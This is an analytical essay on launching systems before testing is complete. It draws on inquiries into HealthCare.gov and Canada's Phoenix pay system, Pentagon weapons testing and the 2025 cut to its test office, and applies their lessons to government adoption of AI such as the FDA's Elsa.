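An agency can defend releasing an AI system before the evidence is complete if the later study takes place and someone is able and willing to withdraw the system when it fails. The drug record suggests arranging for both before release, for example with an approval that expires unless the agency renews it. More than half of the confirmatory drug studies were late when delay had few consequences for companies. An AI vendor that already has its contract and its users would have no more reason to hurry than those companies did.

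The agency should also start the study before everyone has the system. A benefits office could introduce an AI system in half its branches and compare their errors with those of the other half. That comparison is no longer possible once every branch has switched. Drug trials have a similar problem, because it is harder to recruit patients when they can already get the drug. The office would need to count wrongly refused claims as well as hours saved, because an early measure of benefit can miss harm, as it did with Avastin.

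Developers update their models so often that a follow-up study of an AI system has to be much faster than one of a cancer drug. Evaluators could publish results in stages and repeat the most important tests on each new version. Evidence about a widely used system should also accumulate faster than evidence about a drug for a rare disease, provided that someone records the system's errors.

The comparison with drug approval is weakest on enforcement. The FDA can keep a drug off the market until the confirmatory study has started, but a government institute that tests a frontier model by voluntary agreement has no such power. A contract or a law could give the institute that power over models that run on the developer's own computers. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so any test whose result could justify withdrawal has to come before then.

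## Official inquiries into government technology launched on a fixed date

When a government orders a new computer system for a set day, building and testing have to share the time before that day. If building overruns, testing usually gets less time. Official inquiries into two failed launches, HealthCare.gov in the United States and the Phoenix pay system in Canada, had access to internal emails, contracts and test records that outsiders seldom see. Their reports therefore give an unusually full account of how officials kept to a date while testing shrank.

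### How HealthCare.gov lost its testing time

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that ran the project, ordered the website's core system in September 2011. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in a 2014 report on the contracts that CMS placed the order before settling what the system should do, because it wanted to start quickly. CMS had not finished writing the rules the site would apply, and it did not yet know how many states would use the federal site instead of building their own. According to HHS OIG, the states had until December 2012 to choose, and CMS was still making decisions about required benefits and the Medicaid application in 2013.

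CMS originally scheduled the final design review for June 2012 and the readiness review, which checks whether a system is fit to go into use, for March 2013. That left six months to fix any problems the readiness review found. In April 2013 CMS extended the design work and moved the readiness review to September. The opening date stayed at 1 October, which left a few weeks at most for fixes. CMS held only part of the September review because the contractor was still building and testing the system. GAO saw no evidence that the responsible board had ever approved the system to move to its next stage.

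A later GAO report examined the testing. CMS staff and contractors told the auditors that they had too little time to run all the tests, partly because CMS was still defining requirements in mid-2013 and the software came late. In September, an independent reviewer counted 45 critical and 324 serious errors in the code and found no sign that anyone was dealing with them. In November, after the launch, the contractor was still telling CMS that it did not have time to fix every defect and retest the code before each release.

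The auditors also found weaknesses that are hard to blame on the date. None of the 14 test plans for the core system had detailed exit criteria, which define in advance what results count as a pass. GAO attributes the gaps partly to an incomplete template. Nine of the 11 plans that CMS produced after the launch still lacked such criteria, so the rush can't fully explain the omission. Nor can the omission by itself explain why the launch failed, because the site was working much better by the time those later plans were written. It may still have made the rush more dangerous, because a team that hasn't defined a pass can more easily call a test finished when time runs out. For 58 of the 83 core system test cases that the auditors checked, the records did not show whether the test passed or failed.

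In August and September 2013, CMS tried to save time by postponing the Spanish-language version, the site for small businesses and a tool for browsing insurance plans. Dropping features early helps protect testing because it leaves less to build and test, but CMS did it in the last few weeks before launch, when other parts of the site already depended on the old plan. The contractor for the system that created user accounts later told HHS OIG that it had planned for too little traffic because it expected the browsing tool to let people look at plans without an account. CMS officials replied that the tool would have required an account anyway. Whoever was right, a test of the whole site would probably have exposed the misunderstanding before launch.

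On 26 September a limited test found that the site could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned. CMS asked the hosting contractor to double its capacity within three days, and the contractor rented planes to bring in equipment meant for other customers. On opening day 250,000 people used the site at once, five times the number CMS had expected. Outages began within two hours, and six people managed to choose an insurance plan that day. In some weeks of October, the site was down about 60% of the time.

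CMS and its contractors had the site working for large numbers of people within two months, and 5.4 million had chosen a plan by the end of the first enrolment period. This recovery supports the view that a government should launch first and repair later. The repairs succeeded because the faults were obvious at once and most people could come back and try again.

### Warnings that did not change the date

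HHS OIG counted 18 detailed written warnings about the project between July 2011 and July 2013. Eleven were reports from one consulting firm, which CMS showed only to its technical staff. Another firm, McKinsey, reported to senior officials, but the deputy chief information officer, who led the technical work, said his staff did not know its findings. The staff who understood the faults therefore did not see the same reports as the officials who could have asked for a later launch date.

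The first obvious failure came in July 2013. In May CMS had asked for a simple feature that would let people create accounts early, due on 1 July. A week after that it still wasn't working properly, and staff had found 105 defects in it. CMS then increased its own staff on the project from 51 to 111, two months before launch. Some people involved thought it was already too late for new staff to learn the work.

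Even so, the inspectors found no sign that CMS's leaders had formally discussed a delay. Technical staff believed they would eventually succeed and were too busy to brief executives. Bad news had also become so common that it no longer alarmed anyone. One CMS official recalled a feeling that "it is always like this on major projects".

By then the agency's leaders had also publicly committed to the date. The House Oversight Committee's *HealthCare.gov Launch* (2014), a fact sheet from the committee's Republican majority, quotes an email of 20 July 2013 from Henry Chao, the official who led the technical work. Chao reminded his team that he and Marilyn Tavenner, the head of CMS, had told Congress under oath that the site would open on 1 October, and he called this a promise to the public. After that testimony, asking for more time would have meant admitting to Congress that the forecast was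 wrong.

The fact sheet also cites a news report that Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, said the law required the October date, the same mistake some of the site's builders made. The decision had been hers. It isn't clear whether she believed before the launch that the law required the date, but if she did, the person best placed to move it thought she couldn't.

CMS had moved such a date before. The website for Medicare Part D, a prescription drug benefit, missed three launch dates and opened three weeks late. HHS OIG suggests that some people working on HealthCare.gov may have assumed that someone would delay that launch too at the last minute. That expectation is dangerous in a large project because it lets people keep working towards a date they privately consider impossible.

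### The memo of 27 September

The agency's chief information officer would normally have signed the core system's interim authorisation. But he, Tavenner and the chief operating officer decided that someone more senior should sign it, because the project was prominent and the security testing was incomplete. Chao and James Kerr, another CMS official, wrote the memo, and Tavenner signed it.

ABC News' *Memo Warns of 'Security Risks' With Health Exchange* (2013) quotes the memo's admission that the security contractor had not been able to test all the controls "in one complete version of the system." CBS News' *HealthCare.gov had "inherent security risks" 4 days before launch* quotes the memo's explanation that the system kept changing during the tests and was not always available. According to the memo, the untested parts left an uncertainty that could be "deemed as a high risk". The memo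 nevertheless treated the opening date as settled, describing the incomplete assessment as "a risk that must be accepted and mitigated" for the site to operate on its first day.

The memo also required CMS to create a dedicated security team, report progress every week and carry out a full security assessment within 60 to 90 days of the opening. The authorisation would expire after six months. At a hearing recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *A Roadmap for Hackers?* (2014), the chairman read out the requirement that the assessment take place in a "stable environment where all security controls can be tested", which the testers had not had before the launch.

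Three senior technical officials also signed a page of the memo, according to the Associated Press' *HealthCare.gov security issues surface* (2013). Teresa Fryer, the agency's chief information security officer, signed the plan too, but she told congressional investigators that she had recommended refusing the authorisation and signed only to acknowledge the level of risk. Someone who saw her signature but not her testimony could easily have taken it for approval.

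Staff normally write a plan to reduce risks after testing has found them, but much of the testing had not happened. CMS added protections for the site as a whole, but Fryer objected that "we couldn't mitigate or remediate those unknown risks." Tavenner could accept responsibility for whatever was wrong with the untested parts, but she had no way of knowing how much was wrong.

The two parties disagreed about what followed. Darrell Issa, the committee's Republican chairman, complained that independent testing did not resume until 9 December and that the testers could not examine half of the site's functions. But that date was 69 days after the opening, within the memo's limit. CBS News' *Security chief* reports that Fryer told Congress the site had passed its December tests and that she would now support extending the authorisation. CMS issued a full one-year authorisation on 12 March 2014,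 before the interim one ran out.

Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, quoted Fryer's statement that nobody had maliciously obtained personal information from the site. The Republican fact sheet describes a fault that disclosed one user's details to the wrong person. Both accounts can be true, since a fault can disclose information without anyone acting maliciously.

CMS did this follow-up work roughly on schedule, whereas drug companies were late with more than half of their confirmatory studies. The expiry date may have helped, because the site would have lost its permission to operate in March without a new authorisation. Congress was also watching closely, which it seldom does for a drug study.

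The memo covered only security, but the launch failed because of faulty code and too little capacity. The account system, which broke down first, had held a full three-year security authorisation since March. The inquiries describe no comparable signed decision about the end-to-end test that CMS skipped. CMS therefore documented the security risk, which did little visible harm in the first months, much better than the risk that shut the site down.

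### Another system with the same date

HealthCare.gov also needed a data hub to check applicants' details against the records of other agencies, such as the tax service. CMS ordered the hub in the same month as the core system and needed both by the same launch date, so the two can be roughly compared. The figures below come from the two GAO reports, except for the authorisations, which come from HHS OIG.

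| | Data hub | Core system |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements when work began | Mostly clear, with a prototype | Many still undecided |
| Share that CMS expected to have ready by September 2013 | 75% | 65% |
| Growth in cost by February 2014 | $30 million to $85 million | $56 million to $209 million |
| Sampled requirements that CMS approved before development | 0 of 67 | 9 of 37 |
| Test plans without detailed exit criteria | 11 of 19 | 14 of 14 |
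| Security authorisation | Full, three years, on 6 September | Interim, six months, on 27 September |

The hub's paperwork was no better than the core system's. CMS had approved none of the sampled requirements, and most of the test plans lacked exit criteria. But the hub had clearer requirements from the start, and its security testing was far enough along for a full authorisation more than three weeks before the opening. This suggests that the fixed date harmed the core system's testing largely because CMS kept changing its mind, even late in the project, about what to build. The hub was also technically easier, as CMS officials pointed out, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from its clearer requirements.

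CMS again had a fixed opening date for the second enrolment period, in November 2014, but this time it cut the list of new features early and tested the remaining ones extensively. If a feature wasn't ready, CMS opened the site without it. HHS OIG credits this approach with part of the recovery. The job was easier the second time because a working website already existed, and an agency can only hold back a feature if the rest of the system works without it.

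### Phoenix

In 2009 the Canadian government began replacing the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. It expected the project to save about 70 million Canadian dollars a year from 2016–17, mainly by replacing about 1,200 pay advisers across the government with 550 staff at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) calls the project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight".

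In 2012 the contractor, IBM, said Phoenix would cost $274 million, but the government had approved $155 million. The three executives in charge did not ask for more. They made the first cuts to fit the budget, removing some functions, deciding not to test others and assigning fewer people to the work. They also shortened the gap between the system's two launches from seven months to two. Altogether they removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, including processing retroactive pay, which the government owes, for example, to someone who has been filling in for a superior. They planned to add these functions after every department had switched to Phoenix.

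The schedule had its clearest effect in June 2015, when the executives cancelled a pilot that would have tested the finished system in one department under real conditions while the old system kept paying people. They cancelled it because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects, and because they could not reschedule the pilot without delaying the launch. The defects were at least as good a reason to delay the launch as to cancel the pilot. Their department did not assess what it would lose by cancelling the pilot.

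The auditors then checked 111 of the 984 functions that the department had said Phoenix needed for its two launches. Thirty were missing when departments began to use the system. Of the other 81, about 16 had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them. So about 41% of the functions checked were either missing or had failed their most recent test. If the auditors' selection was typical, the same was true of about 400 of the 984. The department did not test Phoenix as a whole before launch, and pay advisers did not complete their final trial of it.

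The people who would operate Phoenix weren't ready either. Planners assumed that each adviser in Miramichi would handle 200 employees' files before Phoenix arrived and 400 afterwards. By July 2015 the department knew each could handle only about 150. The centre could therefore handle 69,000 of the 92,000 files it already had, but the executives still intended to send it another 92,000.

In January 2016, 14 departments and agencies reported serious concerns, including failed and unfinished tests. On 11 February the consulting firm Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay arrangements and running the old system alongside the new one. The executives did not consider Gartner's advice before they launched Phoenix in 34 departments and agencies on 24 February.

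Another outside review did conclude that Phoenix was ready. The executives had helped write its questionnaire and approved its list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The review also found security risks and untested contingency plans, so its conclusion did not follow from its evidence.

By then a delay looked expensive. Officials told the heads of other departments that they lacked the money and the pay advisers to keep the old system running. This was partly because the original plan counted on savings from cutting those advisers. Each step towards those savings made it harder to postpone the launch, whatever the tests found.

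On 18 February the executives told the deputy minister, the department's most senior official, that everything was ready, but did not mention the major problems they knew about. The auditors found no document recording the decision to launch Phoenix, so they had to infer who had made it from documents that gave the executives responsibility for it. With HealthCare.gov, the official who signed the memo was at least informed in it that the security tests were incomplete, and investigators could later question her staff about it.

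The consequences for employees grew over the following year:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Employees with errors in their pay of 6 April 2016 | 30% |
| Employees with errors in their pay of 19 April 2017 | 51% |
| Overpayments and underpayments outstanding at the end of June 2017 | More than $520 million |
| Pay requests outstanding in June 2017 | More than 494,500 |

There were about 1.7 outstanding requests for every employee the government paid. Better testing would not have prevented all of this, because the backlog was already growing before the launch, when the government moved pay work to inexperienced staff in Miramichi. But the dates suggest that more time between launches could have helped. The second launch added 67 departments and agencies on 21 April 2016, only 15 days after the payday on which, auditors later found, 30% of employees had errors in their pay. If the executives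 had kept the original gap of seven months, the first launch could have partly replaced the pilot they had cancelled.

### The sequence in the two projects

In both cases officials committed to a result before they knew what it would require. CMS promised a date before it had settled the site's requirements, and the Canadian government counted on savings from a system that turned out to cost far more than its budget. When the work fell behind, managers dropped the tests that needed a complete system, which were the tests most likely to have changed someone's mind about launching.

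Both teams could have changed course earlier, when it would have been easier. In March 2013, CMS's own contract documents included an estimate that only 65% of the core system would be ready by September. With more than six months left, CMS could have dropped features in an orderly way, arranged another way for people to enrol or announced a later date. The Phoenix executives knew about their shortfall in 2012, almost four years before the launch. A rule requiring managers to reconsider the launch date as soon as such an estimate appeared would have been more useful than another warning in the final month, when too many people had made plans around the launch.

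An agency that must have an AI system in use by a certain day could easily repeat this sequence. Even if the model is ready, someone still has to connect it to the agency's records, decide which cases it may handle and train the staff before anyone can test the whole service. The comparison is weaker for an outside institute testing a finished frontier model, because the institute doesn't have to wait for dozens of separately built parts.

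AI errors may also be harder to notice. HealthCare.gov's failure was obvious within two hours, and Phoenix's victims could compare their pay with what they expected. If an AI system wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person may have no way to tell that the refusal is a mistake. An official who plans to launch first and repair later may therefore never receive the complaints that would reveal such errors.

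### The bias of after-the-fact inquiries

Governments order inquiries like these because something has gone badly wrong. Investigators who know the outcome can pick out the warnings that came true, and 18 written warnings look damning in a report on a failed launch. Judging how much attention such warnings deserved would also require counting them in projects that succeeded.

Suppose a government launches 100 systems on fixed dates and ten fail (these figures are invented). Nine of the ten failures had serious written warnings, but so did 45 of the 90 successes. An inquiry into the failures would find that 90% of them had warnings. But only nine of the 54 projects with warnings failed, so an official who received one would face a risk of about 17%, compared with about 2% (one in 46) for a project without a warning. That difference makes the warning well worth acting on. Yet five times out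 of six, an official who ignored it would see the project succeed and learn that warnings are usually wrong. The CMS officials who were used to trouble on large projects may have learned something similar.

Interviews add to the problem, because people remember their doubts differently once they know they were justified. HHS OIG interviewed 86 people after the launch, some of whom had reason to protect their reputations. The inspectors also read thousands of documents, and the Auditor General of Canada analysed the emails of ten senior executives, including the three in charge of Phoenix. Evidence written before a launch is much less affected by hindsight. The Canadian auditors concluded that the decision to launch Phoenix was unreasonable given the information available at the time. The untested functions and cancelled pilot support that conclusion regardless of what happened afterwards.

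Auditors also look for departures from good practice and will find some in almost any large project. For example, CMS kept writing test plans without exit criteria after HealthCare.gov had recovered. GAO and the inspector general studied the same agency and many of the same events, so their reports count as one case. Their agreement makes the account of HealthCare.gov more reliable, but it doesn't show that the launch was typical.

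Inquiries into failures can therefore show how a team loses its testing time, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. An audit office could gather better evidence by choosing which projects to study when a government first announces their launch dates. It would record the planned tests and any warnings as they came in, and follow every project to the end, including those that launched on time and worked.

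## Audits and test reports on weapons fielded to a schedule

A Pentagon office tracks a standing list of American weapons programmes, including the ones that go well, and reports on them every year. These reports are close to the kind of record that those inquiries lacked.

### The Pentagon's test office

A new American weapon goes through two kinds of test. The contractor and the military service buying the weapon run developmental tests to find faults while the design can still change. Operational tests come later. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) quotes their legal definition, a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". The largest programmes may build only limited numbers of a weapon, which is called low-rate production, until operational testing is complete.

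The services also run the operational tests, but the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the plans and writes an independent report on the results. Congress created the post in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). The director reports to Congress as well as to the Defense Secretary, which makes it hard for a service to withhold a bad result. *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, calling the office "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly.

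The director can refuse a test plan but does not decide whether to field the weapon. Acquisition officials decide whether a fault is worth the delay needed to fix it, as DOT&E (2014) explains in a briefing on the value of operational tests. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives the office's verdicts for the year to September 2025 and for the nine years before:

| Verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
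|---|---|---|
| Effective in its missions | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable (reliable, safe, usable by trained troops) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Able to survive attack, including cyberattack | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

Over the nine years, about half of the weapons judged for effectiveness fell at least partly short, by which time their developers had usually done most of their own testing. A programme that skipped the operational test to meet a date would have left troops to discover many of those weaknesses. The low figures for 2025 may be due to chance. With so few weapons, results that low would occur by chance about one year in five for effectiveness and about one year in seventeen for suitability.

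### A missile defence ordered for 2004

In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin fielding a defence against long-range missiles by 2004, and it set a date of September 2004. The main part of the system, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, launches an interceptor that releases a "kill vehicle" to collide with the enemy warhead in space. The test office had reviewed an earlier version in August 2000, after two of three attempts to hit a target had failed, and concluded that the results justified further development but not deployment. President Clinton left the decision on whether to deploy it to his successor.

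GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004) describes the state of testing about seven months before the September deadline. The Missile Defense Agency, which ran the programme, had not flight-tested any component in the form troops would use. It did not plan to use Cobra Dane, a critical radar in Alaska, in a flight test before the deadline. It had not yet tried both of its new boosters in an intercept, and it planned no flight test of the whole system. Predictions of how well the defence would work therefore rested on analysis and simulation of the separate parts.

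The test office had made 50 recommendations in 2000. The agency was acting on most of those about flight tests, but much of the work would finish after September 2004. For example, it was adding five regions for intercept attempts but would have tested in only one by then. It postponed full ground tests of the kill vehicle to pay for other priorities. The flight tests planned up to September 2007 also left out certain countermeasures that the test office thought an enemy could easily use.

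Three of the five intercept attempts between October 1999 and December 2001 succeeded, according to a table by the Arms Control Association. In December 2002, the month of the president's order, an attempt failed because the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster. GAO reported in April 2004 that problems with the new interceptor had delayed later attempts by more than ten months. According to *The Pathetic State of National Missile Defense* (Isaacs, 2005), the next test came on 15 December 2004, and the interceptor never left the ground. Deployment of the first ten interceptors was still due to finish the following month. The programme went two years without attempting an intercept, but the fielding schedule slipped by only a few months.

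Supporters of fielding the system anyway argued that a limited defence was better than none. Donald Rumsfeld, the Defense Secretary, promised only "a very preliminary, modest capability", and the agency expected to improve it in stages. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Technical Realities* called on the agency to halt deployment until the system had passed realistic tests.

An example with invented figures helps to weigh these positions. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting and failures are independent, four interceptors fired at one missile have a 94% chance of stopping it. If there is also a 40% chance that all the interceptors share a hidden fault that makes them miss, such as software that mistakes a decoy for the warhead, the chance of success drops to 56%, and firing more interceptors can never raise it above 60%.

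A 56% chance is still much better than nothing, so the lack of testing did not in itself make early fielding a mistake. The president's beliefs about the system mattered more, because someone who thinks the figure is 94% may take risks in a crisis that make no sense at 56%. Rumsfeld's modest description and GAO's public list of what nobody had tested gave some protection against that overconfidence.

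The argument is weaker for most AI systems. In peacetime an interceptor sits in its silo, and a fault wastes money but seldom hurts anyone. An AI system that handles benefit claims affects people every day, and if it makes more mistakes than the staff it replaced, the public would have been better off without it.

Later results were better but came slowly. In a 2017 test the system hit a target resembling an intercontinental missile, but Inside Defense reported that the agency had kept important parts of the system away from independent cybersecurity testers. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of the 2025 annual report, says the defence has demonstrated that it can protect the country from a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. That ability depends on the full network of sensors, some of which did not exist in 2004. The test office still wants more realistic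 targets and better-checked simulations, and in December 2024 it rejected the agency's overall test plan because the plan provided too little for future flight tests. The system did become useful, but its present abilities don't show how well it would have worked in its first years.

### Buying weapons while testing continues

Air defences used in combat can do direct harm. In an operational test in 2002, the Army's Patriot system with its new PAC-3 missile failed to meet all its key requirements. The Pentagon postponed the decision on full-rate production, but the Army kept buying the missiles in two-year batches. In Iraq the next year, Patriot did well against simple ballistic missiles, as expected from the test, but Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three allied airmen.

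The 2014 study of programme delays, which recounts this history, also reports that the Army has since operationally tested each major release of Patriot's software. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), a draft update, lists the full-rate production decision as at least 17 years late. The rule against mass production before successful testing therefore did little to keep Patriot from troops, but the Army still learned from the tests what to repair. Because AI models are updated often, testing each major release also suits them better than a single test before the first release.

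In a better-known case of such concurrency, the Pentagon was buying F-35 fighters every year before operational testing had begun. The director's report for 2017 gave late 2018 as the expected start of that testing, according to Inside Defense, while the previous director, Michael Gilmore, had predicted it might slip to 2020. The 2014 study had already put the delay in the aircraft's entry into service at up to six years.

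*F-35 Still No Finish Line in Sight*, by POGO, a watchdog group that has long criticised the aircraft, describes the programme office's proposal to declare the development phase over and replace the remaining work with an upgrade programme. The test office called that plan "not executable due to inadequate test resources", and POGO saw it as a way to hide delays. Whatever the motive, moving work into a later upgrade allows managers to say that a phase ended on time. The Phoenix executives similarly postponed more than 100 functions of the Canadian pay system.

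Concurrency also makes faults more expensive to fix the later a test finds them. Suppose, for illustration, that a factory delivers ten aircraft a month and a fault costs $2 million per aircraft to correct. The refit costs $120 million if a test finds the fault after six months, and $600 million after thirty. Each month that managers postpone the test to protect the schedule adds $20 million, and officials may become less willing to hear about faults. GAO warned in 2017 that several programmes were exposing themselves to "undue cost and schedule risk" by developing hardware and software during production.

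Refitting an AI system usually costs little, but a government office may have reorganised its work around the first version and trained its staff to use it, and those costs grow with time.

Weapons can be delivered before testing is finished, and testing can continue after delivery. The decision on full-rate production of the MQ-9 Reaper drone slipped by more than seven years without affecting deliveries, and troops got the aircraft while evaluation continued. But managers have little reason to finish the tests when the decision can slip for so long without affecting deliveries.

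The Pentagon now has a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, which skips some of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Congress gave the test office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of these programmes. By February 2026, the office had 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on its list. Some of the others may be too small or too early in development to need oversight, but staff told GAO they worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests.

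The test office could not make a full assessment in ten of its 28 evaluations in fiscal 2025 because early fielding and early testing had not produced enough data. It judged the testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 cases, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Its reasons included a lack of operational testing before early fielding, poor simulations, and test ranges that could not reproduce combat. These proportions were similar to those of the previous nine years, so there is no sign that haste suddenly made testing worse in 2025, but they do suggest that evidence is often incomplete when weapons are fielded early.

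### Whether testing causes delay

People who want to cut testing often say that it delays programmes. The test office has studied this question more than once. In *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* (2011), its director, Gilmore, described the first study, which covered 67 major programmes with long delays or large cost overruns. The 2014 update covered 115 programmes that had slipped by at least six months.

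| Cause of delay | 2011 study | 2014 study |
|---|---|---|
| Tests found a fault in the weapon | 56 of 67 (84%) | 87 of 115 (76%) |
| Problems in carrying out the tests | 8 of 67 (12%) | 26 of 115 (23%) |
| Problems in carrying out the tests were the only cause | 1 of 67 | 0 of 115 |

The only case in the 2011 study was an Army command system whose test was delayed a year because the unit due to try it had gone abroad. Most programmes had several causes of delay. In 2014, 72 of the 115 had trouble with funding, scheduling or management, and 61 had trouble with manufacturing, software or fitting the parts together. Sixteen of the 26 programmes that had problems carrying out tests were Navy programmes, and the cause was often that ships or targets were not available.

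Both studies conclude that the faults found in testing usually cause the delays, and the tests themselves seldom do. That distinction may not satisfy a minister who has promised delivery by June, because without the test the weapon would have arrived on time, with the fault in it. In each of the 87 programmes, someone had to deal with a fault before going further, and a fixed delivery date makes that much harder.

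The 2014 figures also suggest the risk of dropping a programme's last tests. Of the 87 programmes, 38 had faults that appeared only in developmental tests, 17 had faults that appeared only in operational tests, and 32 had both. If managers had stopped after developmental testing, they would have found no performance faults in those 17 programmes and missed some of the faults in the 32 that had both kinds.

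The test office had an interest in the result. Inside Defense noted in 2014 that the findings could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. The office also decided which cause to assign to each delay. But the Pentagon's acquisition side, which had heard most of the complaints about testers, commissioned a separate study in 2011 and found no significant evidence that testers usually add unplanned cost or time. That study relied on interviews with senior officials, some of them testers. It is reassuring that the two agree, though both came from inside the Pentagon.

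The studies covered only programmes already in trouble, so they can't show whether programmes with more testing slip more often. They also counted the causes of delay without working out how many months each one added. Most importantly, Gilmore measured delays against the most recently published schedule. If a programme planned two years of testing and took two years, the testing caused no delay by this measure, even if someone thought one year would have been enough. The studies therefore refute the claim that testing is the usual reason programmes miss their dates, but they don't show how much sooner a weapon could arrive if planners allowed less time for tests.

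Gilmore found that across 78 programmes, operational testing added an average of 0.65% to the total cost of acquiring the weapon, and only seven programmes spent more than 1.5%. The expense looks much larger to a manager because it falls in one or two years near the end, when little money or time remains. That may be why managers are tempted to cut testing even though it adds little to the total cost.

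A similar count would be useful for AI. If developers and institutes recorded why each release was delayed, outsiders could see whether the testers were slow, the model arrived late, or the tests found something that needed repair. Developers and institutes would also need to record how long the tests were meant to take, which the weapons studies left out.

### The 2025 cut to the test office

On 27 May 2025 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the test office to shrink. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy weapons rapidly. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. The order also ended the office's support from outside contractors, chiefly the Institute for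 Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that held the Pentagon's test data.

Sources differ on the size of the staff cut at the Pentagon's testing office. A defence official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the previous staff at 94, including 82 civilians. The order left 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one leader, a cut of about half. GAO counted authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30, a cut of about three quarters. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled.

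GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's authorised civilian posts recovered from 30 in June 2025 to 45 in January 2026, though unevenly across teams. The team that assesses cybersecurity fell from ten posts to five, then recovered to nine, while the land warfare team fell from 19 to four and recovered only to five.

The list of weapons under oversight shrank as well, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had been cancelled or merged with others, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight. The workload, measured roughly as programmes per authorised civilian post, rose from about two to almost six, then fell to just under four by January 2026. The true increase was probably larger, because the office had also lost its contractors for a time.

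Critics doubted from the start that so few people could do the work. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, had told USNI News that it would lack the resources for its legal duties, especially the annual report. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* notes that the programmes dropped from operational test oversight included the Army's new rifle, which was meant to replace the family of rifles whose failures had helped lead to the office's creation.

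GAO's audit, published in June 2026, supports part of this criticism. The officers who assess individual weapons said they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. For about two months they also had trouble getting test data, because work on the contractor's agreement had stopped. They warned that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes, which gives the Pentagon's case some support. The officers' warning is a forecast, and their own office had lost most of its staff, so it does not establish that a faulty weapon has already reached troops.

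The annual report offers little evidence of damage so far. The office still published it, in March 2026, and the proportion of adequate tests had hardly changed. But fiscal 2025 ended only four months after the order, and most of the tests in the report would have been planned well before it was issued. The chapter on missile defence lists 22 test events. The office's staff observed three of the 14 held by the end of May and two of the eight held afterwards. That is no real change, although the two later tests they observed were computer simulations.

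If the officers are right, the harm would be hard to see, because the office that records shortfalls has fewer people to look for them. A fall in reported faults could mean that weapons had improved or that the office had missed more. The office's work now also includes AI, and in fiscal 2025 it completed a report for the Senate on testing whether AI systems survive attack. The Pentagon has also set dates for adopting AI models.

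Outsiders have also lost easy access to the existing record. By the end of July 2026 the office had removed its unclassified annual reports, including years-old ones, from its public website. A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable for a large collection of documents describing faults in weapons still in use, but the law already lets the office put sensitive findings in a classified version and requires an unclassified one that anyone may circulate. Removing the links also hid little, since POGO found the files still reachable on 17 August and published copies.

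Congress has responded mainly by restating what it expects. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Defense Secretary to request enough money for the test office to carry out its legal duties, including money for outside research centres. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren and Democratic Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement and had given no analysis to justify the cuts. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programmes, because current law allows the test office to stop overseeing them.

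## Government AI adopted under dated orders

Since 2024, some orders from American officials have set deadlines for giving government staff an AI system, while others have set deadlines for agencies to test their AI systems or stop using them.

### Elsa at the FDA

On 8 May 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, gave every FDA centre until 30 June to adopt a generative AI system. The order followed a pilot with scientific reviewers, for which the FDA (2025) cited favourable reactions. Makary said he was "blown away", and a deputy director reported that review tasks that used to take three days now took minutes. The announcement did not include an error rate, the number of participants or a comparison with unaided work. The law firm King & Spalding remarked on how little detail it contained.

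The system, called Elsa, went live on 2 June, four weeks early. It is a language model that reads, summarises and drafts text. The FDA listed uses including summarising reports of side effects and comparing drug labels. In its launch announcement, the agency covered security in some detail, saying that Elsa runs in a protected government cloud and that its models do not learn from data that drug companies submit. It gave no comparable detail on how often Elsa's summaries were right.

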